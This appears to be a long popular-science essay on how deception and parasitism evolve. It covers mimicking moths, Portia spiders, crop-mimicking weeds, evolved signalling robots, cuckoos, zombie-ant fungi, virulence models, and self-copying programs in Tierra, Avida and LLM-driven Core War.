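Species can evolve similar signals that they produce in very different ways. Tiger moths click when they hear a bat. *Yponomeuta* moths are toxic but deaf, so they cannot time their clicks to an attack. *Deaf moths employ acoustic Müllerian mimicry against bats using wingbeat-powered tymbals* (O'Reilly, Agassiz and colleagues, 2019) reports that a ridged patch on their hind wing clicks as the wing beats, throughout flight, and that these clicks closely resemble a tiger moth's. Constant clicking could attract bats from a distance, but the clicks are quiet and carry only about as far as a bat's sonar can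 detect the moth anyway.

### Predators that lure their prey

A mimic can also resemble something the receiver wants. Biologists call this aggressive mimicry when the mimic is a predator. One Australian katydid, a relative of the crickets, eats male cicadas, which sing and then listen for a female's reply. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) reports that the katydid clicks at the right moment in the song, which draws the male in. It can answer many species it has never encountered, probably because the songs of insects that duet this way share features.

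*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders, often in those spiders' own webs. A web-building spider learns what is in its web largely from vibrations in the silk. *Portia* plucks and pulls the silk with any combination of its eight legs and two palps (short limbs beside the mouth). Some of these vibrations resemble those of a small trapped insect, and the owner of the web comes to investigate.

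*Portia* eats many kinds of spider, and different kinds respond to different vibrations. *Spider flexibly chooses aggressive mimicry signals for different prey* (Jackson and Wilcox, 1993) showed that *Portia* finds the right signals partly by trial and error. It sends out a variety of signals, then narrows them down to those that get a useful response, which it sees or feels through the web. *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* (Jackson and Nelson, 2011) later found the same method in a fourth species of the genus.

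The prey may be able to kill *Portia*, so a fast response from it is not always useful. Jumping spiders that hunt this way provoke small web-builders into a full attack on an insect that isn't there, according to *Extended spider cognition*. With larger, more dangerous web-builders, they use other vibrations that draw the spider to the edge of its web without setting off an attack. *Portia* also crosses a web faster when wind is shaking it, according to AnimalWise's *Portia, Queen of Spiders* (2011), which describes work by Wilcox and Jackson.

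The spiders do all this with a brain that would fit on a pinhead. To test whether their trial and error is a narrow instinct that works only in webs, researchers gave them a problem that they are unlikely to meet in nature. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reviews these experiments. A spider stood on an island in a tray of water and could leave by leaping or by swimming. The researchers chose at random which method would work. If the spider used that method, they made waves that carried it to the next piece of dry land. If it used the other, they washed it back to the island.

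Seven species that use aggressive mimicry tended to repeat a choice that had worked and change one that had failed. Two related species not known to use it showed no sign of this. In the Philippines, *Portia* from a rainforest with many kinds of prey spider also relied more on trial and error, both in webs and on the island, than *Portia* from a pine forest with fewer kinds. Cross and colleagues suggest that skill at the island problem may be a by-product of evolving flexible deception.

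Web-builders could protect themselves by ignoring faint vibrations, but they would then miss real meals. The threshold rule also applies here, with q as the share of such vibrations that come from *Portia*. If being eaten is as harmful as losing 500 meals, responding is worthwhile as long as *Portia* causes fewer than about one in 500 of them. Selection for more suspicious prey is therefore weak where *Portia* is rare, another example of the rare-enemy principle. Prey also have to react quickly. *Deceptive pollinator lures benefit from physical and perceptual proximity to flowers* explains that senses and brains trade accuracy against speed and efficiency, and that predators exploit the resulting biases.

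*Portia*'s use of trial and error probably leaves its prey worse off. If a population of web-building spiders evolved to ignore one pattern of vibration, a predator with a fixed signal would go hungry until its lineage evolved another, but *Portia* could try a different pattern the same day.

### Weeds that look like crops

Farmers who weed by hand are also receivers, since they pull out the plants they recognise as weeds and leave the ones they take for the crop. Over many seasons, this has produced weeds that are hard to tell from crops. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* gives two classic cases. False flax looks like cultivated flax, matures at about the same time and has seeds of similar size. Some varieties of barnyard grass resemble rice.

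The selection can be very strong. Suppose that a farmer pulls out 90 percent of ordinary weeds but only 60 percent of those that happen to look like the crop, and that the survivors of both types leave equally many seeds, which grow into plants of the parent's type. Four times as many of the lookalikes survive, so the ratio of lookalikes to ordinary weeds quadruples every season. If lookalikes start as 1 percent of the weeds, they make up 72 percent after four seasons. (The numbers are invented, and real inheritance is less tidy.)

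Weeds can even gain useful variation from the crop they mimic. Weedy rice is a close relative of cultivated rice that competes with it in the field. *Genomic divergence during feralization reveals both conserved and distinct mechanisms* compared whole genomes of Japanese weedy rice and found that some strains had crossed with the crop. These strains had gained genes for shorter stems, which help them pass for the crop, but also genes for seed dormancy, a typical trait of weeds. Because this evidence comes from genomes rather than a weeding experiment, it shows where the genes came from more clearly than how much weeding favoured them.

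Rice farmers chose which plants to pull out, but they could remove only the weeds they could identify, so they unintentionally favoured weeds that looked like rice. Other methods of control select for other ways of escaping it. Herbicides, for example, kill weeds regardless of appearance, and weeds have evolved resistance to them.

### Deception without intention

Biologists often define deception by its effect, because mimics such as moths and grasses don't know they are misleading anyone. Functional deception is sending a signal that benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, whether or not the sender intends it. The definition covers edible moths that click like toxic ones, the vibrations of *Portia* spiders, cuckoo eggs that match those of another bird, and misleading claims by language models that compete for an audience. It excludes toxic moths that share a call, because their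 signal is true.

Deception keeps working only if receivers benefit, on average, from responding to the kind of signal being imitated. If most of the vibrations in a web came from *Portia*, web-builders that ignored them would leave more offspring, and the lure would stop working.

What stops more senders from cheating? Let G be the sender's gain if the receiver believes a false signal, K the cost of producing it, d the chance that the receiver detects the fake, and P the penalty if it does. Faking pays on average only if

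(1 − d)G > K + dP

If a successful fake gains G = 10 and there is no cost or penalty, faking is worthwhile even when receivers detect 90 percent of fakes, because a failed fake loses nothing. If each attempt has a cost of 2, faking is worthwhile only while receivers detect fewer than 80 percent. Adding a penalty of 20 for each detected fake lowers that threshold to about 27 percent. Cost, detection and punishment can therefore each keep a signal honest, and they work best together.

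Signalling has to be harder or riskier for cheats than for honest senders, or honest senders would give it up too. In many toads, for instance, a deep croak requires a large body, so a small male cannot easily sound like a big one. Receivers can also protect themselves by detecting cheats, as did the three red bats that learned to tell the edible moth from the toxic one. In one species of paper wasp, facial markings indicate fighting ability, and rivals are more aggressive towards wasps whose markings do not match their ability.

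Signals are also more likely to be honest when sender and receiver benefit from the same outcome. This is hard to test in animals because researchers cannot easily change how closely group members are related and then wait hundreds of generations.

### Robots that evolved to mislead

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, got around this by evolving robots in a computer simulation. Groups of ten robots searched an arena three metres square for food. A food source and a poison source both gave off red light, and robots could tell them apart only from very close. Over ten one-minute trials, each robot gained a point for every twentieth of a second it spent at the food and lost one for every twentieth at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light, which the others could see, without losing points.

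Each robot was controlled by a small neural network that turned ten sensor readings into three outputs, one for each of the robot's two tracks and one for its blue light. An artificial genome of 240 bits, random at the start, set the strengths of the network's 30 connections. After each generation, the researchers recombined and mutated the genomes of the best 20 percent to produce the next 1,000 robots. They ran the experiment for 500 generations, 20 times under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robots in a group were identical or unrelated, and whether the researchers selected the best individuals or the best groups.

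Helpful signals evolved when the robots were identical and the best groups reproduced. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near the poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Signalling at the food scored higher on average, about 260 against 197, but no population switched from one system to the other in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal or only its response would have done worse.

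Unrelated robots selected as individuals had a reason not to share, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away from it. In all 20 runs, these robots evolved to shine their blue lights far from the food. In 17 of those runs the robots were nevertheless attracted to blue light, and the groups found less food than similar groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

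Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots evolved an attraction to blue light before any of them used it to mislead others. Early robots flashed at random. As more of them evolved to stay at the food, more blue light came from there, so approaching it helped robots find food. Once most robots approached blue light, a robot that lit up elsewhere could draw competitors away from the food. The attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect if the signal had become misleading.

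Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed this process more closely in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, again with unrelated robots selected as individuals. In a control experiment, robots that had to flash at random soon evolved to approach blue light and kept doing so for all 500 generations. When flashing could also evolve, the information the light gave about the food peaked in generation 16 and then dropped steeply. Robots became less likely to flash near the food than anywhere else, and by the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never flashed near it.

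Yet the blue light always carried some information about where the food was, and on average the robots remained slightly attracted to it. As fewer robots flashed at the food, the light became a poorer guide and the others responded to it less, so a robot that still flashed there lost little by doing so. Selection against flashing became too weak to remove the mutations that kept producing it. The population settled into a mixture in which 11.2 percent of robots still flashed for more than half their time at the food, and about a third avoided blue light.

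The controllers evolved in the 2007 experiment produced the same behaviour in real robots as in simulation. But senders and receivers belonged to one population, so neither experiment was an arms race between two lineages. The researchers also chose the criterion for success, which was time spent at the food. Like the farmers, they produced deception without selecting for it directly. It evolved because it helped individual robots spend more time at the food. When the researchers selected whole groups of identical robots by the same criterion, the lights stayed informative.

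## Parasites and the hosts they exploit

A warbler that mistakes a cuckoo's egg for its own spends weeks raising the cuckoo's chick. The cuckoo is a parasite: it reproduces using resources or machinery taken from a host, harming the host in the process. It makes its own eggs and leaves only the incubation and feeding to the host. Viruses are an extreme case because they carry genes but have no machinery for copying them, so they depend entirely on their host's cells. Some writers also use the word "parasite" for certain self-copying computer programs and for chatbot personas.

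Parasitism tends to evolve wherever copying or care takes a lot of effort and getting it from others takes less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an egg takes 1 unit of a bird's effort and raising the chick takes another 9. With 40 units, the bird can raise four chicks itself or lay 40 eggs in other birds' nests. If all the chicks it cares for survive, laying elsewhere is better as long as more than 10 percent of those eggs succeed. The zoologist Claire Spottiswoode told Popular Science that this way of life has evolved seven separate times in birds, and also in many insects and one fish. But only about 1 percent of bird species live this way, partly because hosts evolve defences.

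### Cuckoo eggs and host defences

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo of Europe and Asia parasitizes small birds. The female visits a nest in the late afternoon, while the host is still laying her clutch. She removes one egg and lays her own in its place in under ten seconds. The cuckoo chick hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and chicks out of the nest. The foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and for two more weeks after it leaves.

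Experiments with model eggs suggest that much of the cuckoo's laying routine evolved to get past hosts' defences. Reed warblers rejected every model that appeared before they had started laying. They also rejected more eggs that appeared at dawn, when the warblers are more likely to be at the nest, and more that appeared alongside a stuffed cuckoo. They got rid of badly matched eggs at 69 percent of nests but accepted 97 percent of well-matched ones. The defences in turn seem to be adaptations to cuckoos. Birds seldom reject odd eggs if they nest in holes, which a cuckoo cannot enter, or feed their young on seeds, which a young cuckoo cannot live on.

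Hosts learn what their own eggs look like and reject eggs that differ too much. How much difference they tolerate depends partly on experience. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* (Xu, Servedio and colleagues, 2023) showed this in American robins. Brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in robins' nests. The researchers put a model cowbird egg or a model robin egg in each nest, then added a deep blue egg a day later. Robins rejected the blue egg at 18 of the 23 nests that first received a cowbird egg, and at 9 of the 20 that first received a robin egg.

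In a mathematical model by Xu and colleagues, the more hosts learned from earlier encounters, the choosier they evolved to be, even though learning might be expected to make evolved discrimination less necessary. The parasites' eggs also came to match the hosts' own more closely. The model fits a pattern among real cuckoos. Hosts of the best mimics reject 60 to 100 percent of foreign eggs, while hosts of poorer mimics reject 0 to 40 percent.

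Even a nearly perfect mimic can fail if its hosts differ enough from one another. In Zambia, the African cuckoo lays in the nests of fork-tailed drongos. Each female drongo lays one type of egg all her life, but the types range from white to reddish brown and from plain to heavily blotched. The cuckoos' eggs cover the same range, and people can't identify some of them until they hatch. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with another drongo's. The nest owners rejected 76 of these eggs, although the researchers had picked close matches where they could.

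From these results they predicted that drongos would reject 93.7 percent of cuckoo eggs laid at random. If every drongo laid the average drongo egg and every cuckoo the average cuckoo egg, the figure would be 35.9 percent. A cuckoo's eggs can match those of some drongos very well but never those of all of them. A cuckoo that laid 20 eggs a year would have about 1.3 accepted, and would produce one chick every four years because predators and accidents destroy most nests. A common cuckoo laying the same number of eggs would produce about five chicks a year. The prediction rests on only 28 cuckoo eggs, so the figures are rough, but the difference between varied and uniform hosts is large enough to trust.

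### Why some hosts accept cuckoo eggs

Rejecting eggs carries a risk, because a host can throw out its own by mistake. Davies worked through the consequences for a reed warbler with a clutch of four. If it always accepts, it raises four chicks from a nest without a cuckoo egg and none from a nest with one. If it tries to reject a well-matched cuckoo egg, it picks the right one 70 percent of the time, breaks half an egg of its own on average, and has 2.5 left. In the other 30 percent of cases the cuckoo survives and the warbler loses everything. Rejecting is therefore worth 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 chicks in a parasitised nest. In a nest with no cuckoo egg, the same mistakes reduce the average from 4 to 3.6. If p is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, rejecting pays when

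1.75p + 3.6(1 − p) > 4(1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 19 percent. Across Britain, cuckoos laid in about 6 percent of reed warbler nests, so warblers that accept well-matched eggs are usually doing the best they can.

Warblers also adjust how readily they reject eggs to the risk from cuckoos. After seeing a stuffed cuckoo on their nest, they rejected 56 percent of eggs that closely matched their own. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 percent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 percent in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected badly matched eggs fell from 75 to 25 percent. Davies considers this too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers were probably responding to how many cuckoos were around.

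Mistakes may be less common in other hosts. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* reports that blackbirds damaged or rejected their own eggs at 5.6 percent of 323 test nests, and song thrushes at 4.1 percent of 121. *Egg rejection in blackbirds Turdus merula* argues that most studies find no such losses. If so, a host could keep its defence long after the parasite had moved on to another species, and the parasite could never benefit from returning.

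The risk of mistakes is also a poor explanation for why the dunnock, a small brown bird that lays plain turquoise eggs, accepts the cuckoo's pale brown, densely spotted egg. The two should be very easy to tell apart. Dunnocks may not have had time to evolve a defence. Suppose that a rare variant never makes mistakes and saves its three remaining eggs whenever a cuckoo has visited. If cuckoos lay in 6 percent of nests, the variant raises 3.94 chicks on average and the others raise 3.76. The variant would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 100 generations, or about 600 if cuckoos lay in only 1 percent of nests, which is the rare-enemy principle again. These are short times in evolution, so a lag can explain acceptance only if the parasite is fairly new or very rare, or if no suitable mutation has spread beyond a few birds. Hosts that cowbirds have used for a long time do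 reject more eggs than new hosts, as the lag explanation predicts. Davies expects that some hosts are at a stable balance and others are still catching up.

### Chicks, and the origin of new cuckoos

Some hosts that throw out odd-looking eggs will still feed a cuckoo chick until it weighs six times as much as they do. *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* notes that a single week-old cuckoo can get enough food by begging as loudly as a whole brood of the hosts' chicks.

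The biologist Arnon Lotem proposed that learning to recognise chicks would be too dangerous for cuckoo hosts. A host that learns from its first clutch sees mostly its own eggs, even if a cuckoo has added one. But if a cuckoo hatches in the host's first nest, it is the only chick the host sees. The host would learn that its young look like cuckoos, and might reject its own chicks for the rest of its life. Grim (2011), in *Ejecting chick cheats*, objects that the argument applies only if recognition has to be learned, and that in many species even first-time breeders reject foreign eggs. He prefers the explanation that hosts that remove most cuckoo eggs rarely meet a cuckoo chick, so there is little selection for recognising one.

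That explanation predicts that hosts whose defences against eggs fail will evolve defences against chicks. Gerygones, small Australian warblers, fit this prediction well. They accept the little bronze-cuckoo's dark eggs, which are hard to see inside the gerygones' enclosed nests, but they pick up the live cuckoo chicks and throw them out. The samples were small, though the researchers filmed the birds doing this.

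Chick rejection can also help split a parasite into new species. In *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation*, Langmore, Grealy and colleagues combined two decades of observations of bronze-cuckoos with DNA from historical specimens. Because hosts reject chicks that look wrong, cuckoos evolve chicks that resemble the hosts' own. When a cuckoo species uses several hosts, the populations that use different hosts diverge in appearance and genes, even in the same area. Across cuckoos generally, the lineages that harm their hosts most form new species fastest.

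The common cuckoo lays eggs of different colours for different hosts but has remained one species. In *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation*, Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues compared the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 cuckoos of a sister species. The background colour of the common cuckoo's eggs comes mainly from DNA that birds inherit only from their mothers, including the W chromosome, which only females carry. A daughter therefore lays eggs of her mother's colour, whoever her father was. Females can mate with any male and still lay eggs that match their host's, so genes keep flowing through the whole species (Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence, *Cuckoos*, 2025). Bronze-cuckoo chicks of both sexes have to look right to their gerygone hosts, which may be why bronze-cuckoos split into separate species and common cuckoos do not.

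A drawback of inheritance through mothers is that it prevents two parents' genes from mixing to form new combinations. Another parasite, the cuckoo finch, also passes on egg colour this way. *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race* suggests that this is probably why the finch cannot copy the olive-green eggs that some of its hosts now lay. The hosts inherit egg colour from both parents, so they can keep producing new types.

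### A fungus that steers ants

Cuckoos have brains roughly comparable to their hosts', but some parasites control an animal's behaviour without having a brain. Fungi of the genus *Ophiocordyceps*, which infect carpenter ants, are one example. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected ants in a Thai rainforest that left their nests in the canopy, came down to low vegetation, bit into the veins on the undersides of leaves and died with their jaws locked. After an ant dies, the fungus grows out of its body and releases spores, and the body's fixed, exposed position probably helps the spores spread.

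The fungus can change an ant's behaviour without invading its brain. *Mechanisms behind the Madness* reports that it grows through the ant's muscles but enters nervous tissue only after the ant dies. It seems to work at least partly through chemicals. *Species-specific ant brain manipulation by a specialized fungal parasite* found that a North American species of the fungus secretes different mixtures of substances when grown beside the brains of different ant species. The fungus killed every ant species tested but changed the behaviour only of those it infects in nature.

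This makes sense if the fungus needs only to trigger a few things that ants can already do. Walking, climbing and biting require a complicated nervous system, which the ant supplies. Over many generations, selection has fitted the fungus's trigger to one kind of brain. A parasite can therefore exploit an intelligent host without being as intelligent itself. But the trigger works poorly on a brain that differs much from the usual host's, whereas a *Portia* spider can find a new signal for unfamiliar prey by trial and error.

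### How much harm a parasite evolves to do

Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in the end, because killing the host seems a poor long-term strategy. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* recounts how this view lost ground in the middle of the twentieth century, when researchers began to consider competition between strains of the same parasite. A strain spreads if it infects more new hosts than its rivals do, whatever that does to the hosts. In a simple model, the number of new infections that one infected host causes is

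R₀ = βS/(μ + α + γ)

S is the density of hosts that can still catch the infection, and β is the transmission rate, which combines how often hosts meet and how likely the parasite is to pass between them. An infection can end in three ways, each with its own rate: the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the infection (α) or recovers (γ). Biologists call α the virulence. The average infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ), so R₀ is the rate at which an infected host infects others multiplied by the average length of its infection.

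If a parasite could change α alone, it would evolve towards zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster usually both spreads more readily and does more damage. Suppose that β rises with the square root of virulence, so β = c√α for some constant c. Each increase in virulence then adds less to transmission than the one before. Setting the derivative of R₀ with respect to α to zero gives

μ + α + γ = 2α, so α = μ + γ

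For example, if μ is 0.01 per day, γ is 0.09 and cS is 2, the best virulence is 0.10 per day and R₀ is about 3.2. R₀ falls to 2.5 for a strain four times as virulent, which spreads faster but kills too soon, and also for a strain a quarter as virulent, which keeps its hosts alive longer but spreads too slowly. At the optimum, half of all infections end in death from the disease. If hosts evolve to recover faster, γ rises, and the best virulence rises with it.

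Transmission need not rise with the square root of virulence. If it rose in direct proportion, R₀ would keep rising too, and the parasite would evolve to be as deadly as it could, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains. The same review cites the myxoma virus of rabbits as a case where R₀ is highest at intermediate virulence. Deadly strains kill rabbits too soon, while rabbits recover sooner from mild ones, according to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*. But *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* points out that the prediction depends on the shape of the relationship between transmission and virulence, which few studies have measured.

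Even with the right shape, the optimum doesn't hold in several situations. When two strains share a host, its death ends both infections, but the strain that multiplied faster will usually have sent out more copies by then. Competition inside the host can therefore favour more virulence than would be best for either strain alone. The equation also assumes that transmission stops when the host dies, but the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* releases its spores from the corpse. If a parasite lives in several host species, its virulence evolves mainly in those that pass it on. A virus that circulates in bats and occasionally infects a person may be very deadly to people, because those deaths hardly affect how many bats it reaches.

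Cuckoos escape the trade-off in another way. A cuckoo chick needs its foster parents alive for about five weeks but does not need their offspring, so it can destroy the whole brood without losing anything.

### From parasite to partner

A parasite that passes from parent to offspring does need the host's offspring. Suppose that an infected host leaves W offspring, that a share v of them inherit the parasite, and that it also infects h unrelated hosts. Its own reproduction is then

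vW + h

If v is 0.9, a mutation that costs the host half an offspring loses the parasite 0.45 infections. The mutation spreads if it gains more than 0.45 unrelated hosts and disappears if it gains fewer. If the parasite cannot reach unrelated hosts at all, h is zero and any harm to the host's reproduction is a loss. Because a tenth of the offspring escape infection, it would even die out unless infected hosts left at least 11 percent more offspring than uninfected ones. It has to become useful to persist. (Some bacteria in insects get around this by killing males, which cannot pass them on, to the benefit of their infected sisters.)

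Experiments support the general idea. In *Molecular causes of an evolutionary shift along the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, Herrera, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied bacteria that live inside amoebae. When the bacteria had to reach new hosts to survive, they evolved to be more infectious and more harmful to their hosts. In aphids, the bacterium *Serratia symbiotica* includes both strains that cause disease and helpful strains that mothers pass to their young. *Vertical Transmission at the Pathogen-Symbiont Interface* treats passage from mother to young as a key step in the evolution from pathogen to helpful symbiont.

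An infection's effect on its host depends on more than the route of transmission. Shapiro, Williams and Turner (2016), in *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli*, found that bacteria infected with the virus grew faster and denser than uninfected ones in small laboratory wells, and that the virus's effect depended on the growing conditions. A partnership can also begin without a parasite. *The giant ciliate Zoothamnium niveum and its thiotrophic epibiont Candidatus Thiobios zoothamnicoli* concludes that the bacteria living on this single-celled organism probably descend from free-living ones, and that each side benefited from what the other produced anyway.

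By-products of this kind make a partnership stable because neither side saves anything by withholding them. Hosts can also keep partners useful by choosing among them. Shapiro and Turner (2014) modelled both cases in *The impact of transmission mode on the evolution of benefits*. They found that more opportunity to infect unrelated hosts could favour helpful partners, because the most helpful ones gained the most new hosts. Transmission from parent hosts to their offspring sometimes hindered the evolution of helpful partners.

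Long association can make a partnership hard to leave. *Mutualism in disguise* describes a group of parasites whose photosynthetic ancestors lost genes they had needed to live alone and came to depend on animals for food. A parasite can depend completely on its host and still harm it, as viruses do. A partnership is safer when each side depends on the other and cannot easily replace it.

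## Arms races between self-copying computer programs

Parasites have also evolved among computer programs. Biologists who study cuckoos or newts mostly have to infer the past from animals alive today. With programs, researchers can save every ancestor, switch off mutation, or remove the parasites and rerun evolution from that point. This makes it much easier to test whether one lineage changed because of another.

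The best-known early system is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote one program that could copy itself and let it evolve.

### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer. Its programs run only inside the simulation, so they cannot escape to other machines. They share one block of memory, which Ray called the soup, with room for about 60,000 instructions. The simulation gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. Programs compete only for memory and processor time.

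A Tierran program is a list of instructions from a set of only 32. In most machine languages, an instruction to jump to another part of the program contains a numerical address, so a small random change sends the jump to the wrong place. A Tierran jump instead uses a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and the simulation looks for the nearest complementary pattern, so 0001 leads to 1110. That pattern may be in a neighbouring program, because Ray let programs read and run one another's code, although each can write only in its own memory.

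Ray's first program, the ancestor, has 80 instructions and does nothing except copy itself. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one position from the other to get its length. It then requests an empty block of that length and runs a routine that copies its instructions into the block one at a time. Finally it divides, which gives the copy its own processor, and starts on the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps.

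The simulation is designed to make mistakes. It stores each instruction as five bits and flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. If this is the only source of error, the ancestor's copy fidelity, the share of its offspring that are exact copies, is about 92 to 97 percent. The simulation also flips bits elsewhere in memory, but less often, and sometimes executes an instruction slightly wrongly.

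When programs fill 80 percent of the soup, a routine called the reaper starts removing them from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back and move forward when they make errors, so the reaper tends to remove faulty programs early and removes the others eventually. Ray set no other goal. Programs that made more copies before the reaper removed them became more common.

### Parasites, and parasites of parasites

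The ancestor and its offspring soon filled the soup with about 375 programs. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions Tierra executed. Ray shows in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* how a single flipped bit can produce one. The ancestor's copying routine begins with the pattern 1100. The mutation changes this to 1110, the pattern that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculates its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only the first 45, so its offspring have no copying routine.

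A 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own because it lacks a copying routine. When it calls that routine, the simulation searches nearby memory for the right pattern and may find it in a neighbour. The short program, a parasite, then copies itself by running the neighbour's code. This does the host no direct harm, but the parasite has less code to copy, so it can outcompete the host where conditions favour small programs. When hosts became rare, most parasites found no copying routine within range, made errors and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles.

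Some programs of 79 instructions resisted these parasites. Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, and it multiplied a little and then died out. The same parasite persisted indefinitely when its hosts were ancestors. Programs of 79 instructions dominated the soup for long periods, while parasites kept appearing and failing to spread. Their smaller size probably doesn't explain their success, because programs of 79 and 80 instructions were evenly matched in contests without parasites.

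Occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame the hosts' resistance. One such parasite descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions replacing an old one. It could live off a resistant host that fourteen other parasites of the same length had failed to invade. This sequence fits the definition of an evolutionary arms race well, because a counter-adaptation in one lineage followed a defence in the other.

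Other hosts, called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite runs this hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine puts the hyper-parasite's location and length in the parasite's processor instead of returning control to the parasite. From then on, the processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct.

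The survivors were closely related, and some evolved to cooperate. Programs of 61 instructions could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each used a pattern at the end of its neighbour to return to its own beginning. Sharing patterns helped them become smaller. Then cheaters of 27 instructions evolved. They sat between two cooperators and captured control as execution passed from one to the other. "They kept coming up with ways to exploit each other," Ray told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers he used.

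Parasites also kept their hosts diverse. Ray started a soup with programs of twenty sizes and no mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest sizes were left. When he added one kind of parasite to the same starting mixture, fifteen sizes of host survived.

### Whether parasites make their hosts more complex

Tierra's hosts mostly became smaller. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) tested whether parasites could make hosts more complex. The study used Avida, a later system in which self-copying programs need to perform logical operations on binary numbers to get the resources to reproduce.

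There were nine such operations. The simplest include NOT, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers and marks the positions where they agree. A program has to build each operation from a single logical instruction, NAND. The researchers measured an operation's complexity by the fewest NANDs it requires, which is one for NOT and five for EQU. The shortest program that performs EQU needs nearly 20 instructions working together precisely.

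The parasites were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same operations, and it then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. Unlike in Tierra, the parasites did not evolve from free-living programs. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that Avida's rules prevent this.

Each population started with a host that could perform only NOT, and harder operations earned no greater reward. Fifty populations evolved with parasites and fifty without, long enough for about 8,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of those without. In a third set of runs, the researchers removed the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up less complex than hosts that had parasites throughout, but more complex than hosts that never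 had any.

Zaman and colleagues argue that escalation alone does not explain why hosts evolved harder operations. A harder operation gives no general protection in Avida, since a parasite that performs a hard operation such as EQU can infect a host that performs the same one. Hosts could in principle have switched back and forth between two easy operations forever, with the parasites following them.

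The parasites seem to have prevented this by keeping their old abilities. Individual parasites often came to perform four or five operations, so they could still infect hosts that returned to an earlier one. Most hosts performed only one, because each extra operation exposed them to more parasites. A host could usually escape only by evolving an operation new to the parasites, and the new ones tended to be harder.

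Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the populations with single individuals. They picked one mutant host that resisted the current parasite, then one mutant parasite that could infect that host, and so on for 50 rounds. Parasites now had little to gain from keeping old abilities, and the hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

Two further experiments separated the effect of facing varied parasites from the effect of coevolution. In one, the mixture of parasites stayed as it had been halfway through an earlier run. In the other, it changed as it had in an earlier run, whatever the hosts were now doing. In both cases, hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond to them. Each side's response to the other therefore mattered in its own right. (Zaman and colleagues use "arms race" only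 for escalation. By the broader definition, these hosts and parasites were in one.)

Coevolution also made the hosts better at changing. Mutations that switched a host from one operation to another in a single step were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. Complex programs can also evolve without parasites. In an earlier Avida study, where programs received more processor time for performing harder operations, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU.

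### Language models and Core War

The mutations in Tierra and Avida were random, whereas a language model can propose changes that are more likely to leave a program working. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project of MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game from 1984. Players write programs called warriors that fight in one shared memory, typically of 8,000 cells. A warrior loses when it executes an instruction that stops it. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the opponent before attacking.

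Each run began with one warrior. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini then wrote new warriors and altered existing ones, and the researchers' software made them fight. A warrior scored points for surviving, and more when few others were still alive. The software kept the best warrior in each of many categories of behaviour, so that unusual strategies had time to improve. The overall winner became the round's champion. In the next round, new warriors had to do well against all the previous champions at once.

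As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved warriors for a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people. A warrior that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7 percent of them on average. The evolved warriors collectively beat or drew with 96 percent, but each was specialized against the opponent it had evolved to fight, and alone beat or drew with only about 28 percent.

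Longer runs produced more general warriors. Across 96 runs, warriors from later rounds did better on average against 317 human-written warriors, and one of the best evolved warriors beat 80 percent of them. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes or wings that evolved separately in different animals. The effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

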